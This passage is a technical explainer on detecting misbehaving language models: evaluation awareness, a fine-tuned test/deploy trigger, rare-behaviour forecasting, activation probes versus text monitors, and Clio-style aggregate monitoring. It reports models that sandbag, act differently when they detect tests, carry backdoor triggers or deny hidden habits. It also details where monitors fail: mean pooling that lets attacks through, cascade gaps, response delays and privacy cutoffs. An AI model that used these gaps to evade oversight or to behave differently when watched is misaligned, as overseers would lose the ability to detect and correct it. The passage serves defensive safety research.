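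A simulation in the paper makes the danger easier to picture. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes it only when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, their failure rates were:

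| | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The cue also limits how different the behaviour can be. If Z is everything the agent can observe that might distinguish tests from use, and R records which of the two it is in, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

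√(2 I(Z; R)),

with the information measured in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69). In the grid this allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points. A more direct argument gives 50, since the guardrails are missing in only half of the real layouts, and the second agent came very close to that. If developers made their tests so realistic that I(Z; R) fell to 0.005, no action could be more than 10 points more likely in use than in testing.

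Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer with a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording from training, the model chose the right label every time on new prompts. With reworded announcements, it chose correctly in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, including one of the 1,440 that announced deployment. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore install a trigger, but this one depended heavily on the exact wording and would rarely have been activated by accident.

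### Models that recognise tests

The cue can be any sign that the model is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than in real use, or worse if it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. The data may explain part of these results, because all the models judged conversations written by Claude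 to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

If a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a conversation as real, then in the sampling bounds ε is the share of tests it misclassifies as real use, and δ is the share of real conversations it classifies correctly. An AUROC of 0.89 guarantees that δ exceeds ε by at least 53 percentage points at some threshold. But the model needs a very small ε to avoid detection in testing. If it misclassified even 1% of tests, a few hundred tests would probably expose the misbehaviour. AUROC doesn't measure whether a model could keep ε near 10⁻⁵ and still classify many real conversations correctly, and 413 test records are too few to measure so small a share.

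Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures don't show how often models consider the question unprompted. The best evidence on that comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant, and added that the model doesn't always express it in words. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that this model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones did.

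For Claude Mythos Preview there are more detailed figures. According to a summary of its system card in *Evaluation Awareness*, researchers who examined the model's activations found signs that it represented the situation as a possible test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A breakdown by turn, meaning each step of a conversation, gives these shares:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
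|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

A text monitor that looked for remarks about testing would have missed most of the turns with clear signs, since only 1.1 of those 7.6 percentage points come from turns with such remarks. The activation method was also unreliable, finding a clear sign in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test.

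Smaller models show a similar gap between activations and answers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 of them with probes and with direct questions. In the smallest Llama model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while the model's usable answers were right only 51% of the time. Probes didn't consistently work better on larger models, and in the Gemma 2 family their AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined, with AUROCs above 0.7.

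### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in use. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the activations associated with that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and little effect on other evaluations.

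The card offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more often in real conversations than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, including in real use. In the second case, suppressing the activations would damage a safeguard that works in deployment, and the test results would be accurate.

Other evidence points to small effects. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but considers the trend worth watching. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two similar results. Sheshadri and colleagues studied 25 models, and only five changed how often they complied by more than one percentage point. Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning a test has limited influence on what a model does. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside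 evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

So the evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that recognition makes them hide serious harm. But the second kind of evidence is harder to get, because most of these comparisons take place inside tests. The remark about harmful instructions shows the difficulty, since a safe model and an unsafe one could both produce the same measurement.

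Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write its own. This keeps the customers' messages, including any triggers they contain. Some cues remain, because the earlier replies still come from the old model. Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages left clear traces of which company's model had written the original replies.

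### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test normally produces one answer, which is either harmful or not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information about each query by measuring its elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer will be harmful. A query with p = 0.01% can look safe when a tester tries it once.

Their method uses the queries with the highest probabilities to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. They convert each p into a score,

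ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. For many random quantities, extreme-value theory predicts that the score exceeded by one query in n follows a straight line once n is large:

ψ(n) = a + b log n.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. On the original scale, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 fraudulent messages and the probabilities at the top fit a line on which that factor is two thirds:

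| Threshold | −log₁₀ p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 messages is likely to succeed on one attempt. But if fraudsters send 100,000 messages of the same kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 10%. Most of that risk comes from messages that each have less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

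Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts were far worse, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Fewer underestimates are an advantage for safety, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

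In most of these tests, the harmful behaviour was one specific sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate directly from the model. When they instead counted any answer containing a key piece of information as harmful, they had to sample at least 100 answers per query. On this smaller test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

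### What the forecast can't reach

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their method corrects for the size of the test set but not for differences between test queries and real ones. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may use it for new purposes. Their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

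A sharp trigger would defeat the method even if the queries were representative. We can extend the line because some test queries come closer than others to eliciting harm. If a secret phrase raises the probability of harm from almost zero to 100%, queries without it need not give any warning. The ten highest scores would then reflect some other weakness, and the method could forecast a low risk with high confidence. As in Srivastava's worst case, only a test that contains the phrase would reveal the problem.

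However, access to the model's internals makes testing for rare answers to a known query much more efficient, because the tester can use importance sampling. The tester alters the model so that it often gives harmful answers, then weights each harmful answer y by p(y)/q(y), its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the rate of harmful answers in the original model. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and each has a weight of 0.00001, the estimated rate is one in a million.

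*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's activations and can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the weights instead and can estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. With 128 answers from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of their estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates requires an enormous number of ordinary samples.

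The white-box evaluator has an advantage here that doesn't come from better data, since both evaluators use the same query. But these methods measure only the randomness in a model's answers to a query the tester already has, so they can't supply a phrase that nobody has thought to try.

Real users may send queries that elicit harmful behaviour testing missed, which is one reason to continue the measurements after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among actual queries and updating the forecast as new ones arrive. The shop could take 1,000 of each day's conversations and have a copy of the assistant, with no power to pay refunds, answer each one 100 times. If the highest probabilities rose, staff would be warned before any customer received a fraudulent refund.

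## Activation monitors compared with text monitors

If the shop replays 1,000 conversations a day, the other 99,000 go unchecked. A second language model could read them all, but if it is about as capable as the assistant, this could double the computation required, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe requires far less computation because it uses activations the assistant has already computed. Researchers have compared the two kinds of monitor on several harms, and the results depend heavily on how they built the probe and how much the text already revealed about the harm.

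### How to build a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their study and the one on Gemini, Google's language model, follow the same five steps:

1. Choose a layer. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by trying an early version of the probe on different layers.
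2. Label examples. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples with high or low stakes. They then removed those that a simple word-counting program could sort confidently, so that the probe wouldn't just learn words such as "trivial".
3. Pool over tokens. Every token has its own activations, and the probe has to combine them into one score for the whole conversation.
4. Train the probe. Software adjusts its coefficients until it gives high probabilities to the harmful examples and low ones to the harmless examples.
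5. Set a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Suppose a probe reads only two activations, with coefficients 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), turns this into a probability of 82%. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations.

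A probe can also read every layer at once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. They estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters still needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, which is 21,000 times as many.

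### How pooling can hide a short signal

The simplest way to pool is to take the mean. With a linear probe, averaging the activations then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. This pooling is a coarse-graining because the operator cannot distinguish conversations with the same average.

Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of 20 harmful tokens scores 5, and the alarm goes off above 0:

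| Length of conversation | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.88 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | 5 |

The mean catches the harmful passage only in the shortest conversation, while the maximum catches it in all three. But the maximum also causes more false alarms as the text gets longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, and the errors are independent, a harmless 100-token conversation sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt sets it off almost every time.

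Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced a compromise in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They keep a running average of the token scores s_t,

m_t = 0.5s_t + 0.5m_{t−1},

and use its highest value. If a single token scores 1 and the rest score 0, the running average reaches only 0.5. Four such tokens in a row take it to 0.94, so a sustained signal counts for more than an isolated spike.

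Kramár and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe pools | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
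| Highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights within 10-token windows, then the highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The two probes in the top rows are linear and use the same training method. The activations therefore contained the information about the attacks, and taking the mean removed nearly all of it. The probes in the bottom two rows are attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Even learned weights spread over too many tokens in a very long prompt, unless the probe applies them within short windows. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem. That probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.17%, but training was 22 times as expensive.

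The pooling rule has to fit the hazard. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best for recognising high stakes, while the maximum and the last token's score did worse. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), however, reports that averaging over all tokens was much worse than using only the last one. The shop would want something close to a maximum to find a single forbidden request in a long conversation, but it would need a rule that draws on the whole conversation to catch a customer whose story slowly changes.

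Labels cause another problem for monitors that run while the model is writing, because each conversation has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about chemistry, and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving more weight in training to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful. The harmless beginning then has little effect on training, while confident false alarms are heavily penalised. They also average the scores over 16 tokens at a time. Each change reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

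### Early results with planted triggers

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes tests of probes on models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. It reports AUROCs above 99% for predicting when such a model would misbehave. The researchers built the probes from general pairs of examples, such as opposite answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

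This matters because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't search the text for it. The probe seems to have detected something about the state the trigger caused rather than the trigger's wording. But it could do so only when a prompt contained the trigger, so testing still has the sampling problem. The probe would be most useful after release, when a real customer might use the trigger. A trigger that researchers plant may also be easier to detect in the activations than a bad habit that a model picks up by accident.

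In the same year, *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, at low false-positive rates and on new kinds of data. It also found that the two made uncorrelated errors, which suggested using both. Tillman and Mossing cite later work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on deception, in which probes often outperformed methods that use only the text.

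### Probes against language models

In one of the broadest comparisons, McKenzie and colleagues tested their monitors on six datasets that differed considerably from the training data, including medical records, mental-health discussions and conversations in which a model uses tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed about a million times less computation.

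The largest language models still did better than the probes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe, which read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The same model caught 55% when asked to judge the text.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run can reverse this result. With 32 examples, the probes' mean AUROC rose to 0.94, and with 256 it exceeded 0.97, better than the 70-billion-parameter text monitor. But the text monitor had no examples to learn from, so the probes' advantage may come as much from the labelled data as from the activations. The probes also made some odd mistakes. A message about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit triggered one, and jokes about serious subjects lowered the probes' scores.

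Tillman and Mossing compared probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o with asking the same model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage contained violence. The direct question worked reasonably well without any training data, but probes did substantially better with enough labelled examples. When there is computing power to spare, the researchers recommend combining the two by putting the question after the passage and applying a probe to the activations at the last token, instead of reading the model's answer. This needs fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe.

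Kramár and colleagues compared probes with three versions of Gemini, all using a fixed prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A selection of the results shows where each kind of monitor was strong:

| Monitor | Overall weighted error | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
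|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 13.51% | 6.06% | 8.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 20.85% | 13.42% | 10.64% |
| Best probe trained on short prompts | 2.50% | 22.01% | 1.73% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 27.41% | 55.41% | 10.64% |
| Linear probe using the mean | 6.18% | 63.32% | 99.13% | 70.48% |

The best probe missed fewer jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and fewer long attacks than any of the language models. Flash was better at recognising attacks that developed over several turns, even though the probe's training data included such attacks and Flash had only its prompt. Kramár and colleagues write that their best new probe outperforms all the language models, but in their detailed results Flash and Pro are slightly ahead overall. The differences among the top monitors are small compared with the uncertainty. The probe has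 a much clearer advantage in cost, at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern with prompts about biological weapons when they compared probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model with text classifiers from the same model family. The probe that used a running average performed between classifiers 2% and 9% of the model's size. The probe that used the mean did worse than a classifier 0.6% of the model's size. The attackers in these tests had targeted other models and did not know about the probes.

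Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' newer probe did better against text monitors. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It beat a small text classifier and almost matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Part of its advantage may come from using the activations of Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier.

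### When the telling text is gone

Most of these studies define harm by what the text contains. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes conversations by reading them, security experts labelled many of the cyberattack prompts, and a language model graded the answers about weapons. An ideal reader of the text could therefore have found all the harm in these tests. The results show how little compute a probe needs to recognise that harm, but not whether it can find harm that the text doesn't reveal.

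One of Tillman and Mossing's tests comes closer to this. They trained probes to detect whether the model had answered a factual question correctly, which a reader may not know. But they kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. A probe could do well on these by learning which subjects the model tends to get wrong, which might also be clear from the wording of the question.

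*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this concern on three behaviours: sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test; sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear; and bias. In ordinary tests of these behaviours, the text often contains evidence of what the model is doing. For example, the system prompt may include the developer's instruction to fail, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to fail.

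The researchers filtered out the tokens that gave the behaviour away and tested the probes again. AUROC fell by between 8 and 38 points, depending on the setting. (A fall of 8 points is a fall of 0.08.) They then trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it, and compared the probes' performance on these models with the unfiltered tests:

| Behaviour | AUROC in unfiltered tests | AUROC on models that never mention it |
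|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.51 is almost exactly chance. The earlier score could have been high even if the probe detects only sandbagging that shows in the text. If 78% of the sandbagging cases show in the text, and the probe ranks all of these above every honest case, they contribute 0.78 to the AUROC. If the probe ranks the other 22% at random, they contribute half of 0.22, or 0.11, for a total of 0.89. The real cases needn't divide this neatly.

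The same paper notes that researchers normally filter such tokens when they test text monitors. If they leave the tokens in when they test a probe, the comparison is unfair, because the text monitor has to infer sandbagging from the model's answers while the probe can use the activations at the words that told the model to sandbag. A fair test would filter the tokens for both monitors or for neither.

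### What only the activations could hold

When a developer doesn't know how training changed a model's weights, the activations can hold information that the text doesn't. The sandbagging models, for example, learned to sandbag in training and didn't write about it.

The linear probes found almost no trace of the habit, but that doesn't prove the activations contain none. The information might be in a form that a linear probe can't use, as in the example of the customer and the courier. It might also be in a different layer, or a probe might need training examples in which the model hides its behaviour. A developer could test the last possibility by training a probe on some silent models and trying it on others. If the probe succeeded and a text monitor trained on the same examples failed, that would be good evidence that the activations contain usable information beyond what is in the text.

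In Anthropic's experiment with planted triggers, by contrast, probes predicted misbehaviour almost perfectly without examples of the trigger or the behaviour. The two results may differ because the triggered models switched into a distinct harmful state that resembled the researchers' examples of danger, while a model with a constant habit doesn't switch states. A probe's success at detecting a planted trigger therefore doesn't show that a similar probe will detect hidden sandbagging.

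### The case for looking inside

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, is more optimistic in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). It argues that a model that deceives strategically has to track the truth and its own deception, so its activations should contain some sign of both. A model that lies reflexively, such as by always answering "no" to a question about its aims, might need to track much less.

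FAR.AI supports its criticism of text monitoring by training three models to exploit different weaknesses:

- The first judges nearly all transcripts accurately, but declares its own transcripts safe when they give help with biological weapons. It recognises them without a label.
- The second writes code that works only for the one test case it has seen, then adds a dubious justification. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepts the code even after a warning about this trick.
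- The third always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and convincingly denies having this habit unless the questioner gives a password.

These examples show that a capable text monitor may not be trustworthy and that a trustworthy one may be too weak. A linear probe avoids the trust problem because it has no goals of its own and can't collude with the model it monitors, although people and models can find other ways to defeat activation monitors. It also partly avoids the weakness problem because it uses the monitored model's own representation of the text.

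But none of the three demonstrations includes a probe that succeeds where the text monitor failed. In the third, a text monitor could also do better by counting how often the word appears across the model's physics answers instead of asking the model about its habits. FAR.AI acknowledges that probes can lose information or pick up the wrong signal, and may generalise less well than language models, which start with broad knowledge of the world.

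Sceptics set a harder test for internal tools, which must improve safety more than simpler methods that look only at behaviour. Finding a pattern in the activations isn't enough if a language model could have reached the same conclusion by reading the transcript. For harms that are visible in text, probes often cost less to run than text monitors but aren't more accurate. For harms that a model never mentions, the results on sandbagging and bias suggest that linear probes don't yet reliably improve on text monitors. The FAR.AI team partly agrees with the sceptics, since it wants evidence that internal methods at least match text monitors in typical cases and are more robust under pressure.

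### Using both

Two monitors can be better than one even if neither has secret information. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% still do when they always miss the same attacks.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than their probe's scores were to the text classifier's. Averaging the probe with the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reduced successful attacks much more than averaging the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for the average using the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues also improved their probe by combining it with a weaker text monitor.

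These gains show that the probe can add usable information for a particular text monitor, not that the information was missing from the text.

To save money, operators usually arrange the two monitors in a cascade. The probe checks every conversation and sends a small share to the text monitor. If the probe costs C₁, the text monitor costs C₂ and the probe escalates a fraction f of the conversations, the cost per conversation is

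C₁ + fC₂.

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the assistant, a text monitor uses 25% as much, and the probe escalates 5.5% of conversations to the text monitor, then monitoring uses about 1.5% as much compute as the assistant. Running the text monitor on every conversation would use 25%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues escalate the conversations with the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies those in between. They sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either monitor alone, though again with wide uncertainty.

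However, the text monitor in a cascade never reads the conversations that the probe confidently clears. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the text monitor recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The system can miss far more cases of a harm that the probe wasn't built to find. If a probe escalates 5.5% of conversations and does no better than chance on hidden sandbagging, the text monitor would receive only about 5.5% of the sandbagging cases. An operator concerned about such a harm therefore needs another way to select conversations, such as a random sample or a separate monitor that reads actions.

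Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on purpose, gives some evidence on complete cascades. In experiments by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on a cascade of two text classifiers. When a probe replaced the first classifier and contributed to the final score, they found one in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find 1.7, with a nearly 50% chance of finding at most one. So the test doesn't establish that the probe made the system harder to break. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the version with the probe needed about an eighth as much.

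### What the companies run

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings helped Google deploy probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe production systems that combine activations with text.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that the company's text monitors include Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning. The newer system in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts a linear probe in front of a text classifier of this kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that this system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

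From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4. The published tests concern dangerous information about weapons, so they don't show how well the system would detect a model that was deceiving its user.

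OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards for customers to detect cyber abuse, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. For its own research, it also uses activation monitors to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They send possible problems to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning to look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards.

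OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covers, far more than Anthropic's 1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sequences of actions. A probe adds very little computation in either case.

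OpenAI also monitors the external version of Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools, and describes this monitoring as parallel to the internal system. But *Path to Astra* mentions only classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, and does not specify whether any of them read activations. This matters because Astra's reasoning has become less reliable as evidence, and OpenAI calls for ways of checking alignment that go beyond reading that reasoning.

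The internal system also depends on people responding in time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both stages take the full time, the model can continue for an hour, and staff may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. The external monitor can stop a task automatically, which leaves less time for harm but also interrupts some legitimate work.

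## Aggregate monitoring across many sessions

The monitors compared so far judge one conversation or task at a time. The shop can also look at all its conversations together, and some harm is visible only that way. If 40 accounts each report one lost parcel, each conversation looks ordinary, but the shop would want to know that all 40 parcels went to the same address.

### How a total hides ten harmful sessions

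The simplest aggregate is the flag rate. At 100,000 conversations a day, the assistant holds ten million in 100 days. Suppose ten of them are harmful, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 10,000 false flags. If they occur independently, their standard deviation is

√(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 100.

The ten real cases therefore raise the total by a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice.

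Now suppose the ten have something in common, such as the delivery address, and the shop sorts its conversations by that feature into groups of equal size. The result depends on how fine the groups are:

| Number of groups | False flags expected in each | Flags in the group with the harm | Chance of at least that many without harm | Groups that would get that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
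| 1 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 46% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 210 | 25% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.35% | 3.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 6 billion | 0.000003 |

The last row uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. With 0.5 flags expected, the chance of ten or more is the sum of e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k! over all k from 10 upwards, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because the shop searched 20,000 groups, the chance that at least one would reach ten flags by coincidence is higher, but still only about 1 in 300,000.

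Fine groups help only if the harmful sessions fall into the same group. If the shop sorts by topic instead, and the ten harmful sessions land in ten different groups, each of those groups gets one extra flag. About 1,800 of the 20,000 groups would have two or more flags by chance, so those ten groups again wouldn't stand out.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent and evenly spread. Real classifiers often make the same mistake across a whole topic, so a group can stand out without containing any harm, and someone still has to read its conversations to check.

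### Clio

The shop can count by address because it already suspects that addresses matter. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that groups conversations without anyone choosing the groups in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Extract facets. Clio records several attributes of each conversation. Software counts some directly, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes others, such as a short description of the task.
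2. Cluster the descriptions. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among these lists, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats.
3. Describe the clusters. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details.
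4. Build a hierarchy. Clio sorts thousands of small clusters into a few dozen broad categories.
5. Explore. Analysts browse the clusters on a map and can colour them by another facet, such as how often the model refused.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio found abuse that no single conversation revealed. Many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, but none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In a third, a few accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the suspicious clusters before acting, and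 Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its other monitors. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged with an average "concern score" from a language model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the language model's score as the truth, so this comparison can't reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook.

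Clio's developers acknowledge a more basic limit. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that some kind of abuse is absent. To protect privacy, it ordinarily deletes clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives an example cutoff of fewer than 50 conversations. With that cutoff, Clio would delete a cluster containing only the shop's ten harmful sessions.

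Anthropic removes the cutoff when it uses Clio to look for abuse, but ten sessions among ten million may still not get their own cluster. With 20,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 500 sessions, so if the ten fell into one of that size, its title would describe the other 490. Analysts would notice the ten only if they also compared the clusters' flag rates, as in the last row of the table.

### Summaries of summaries

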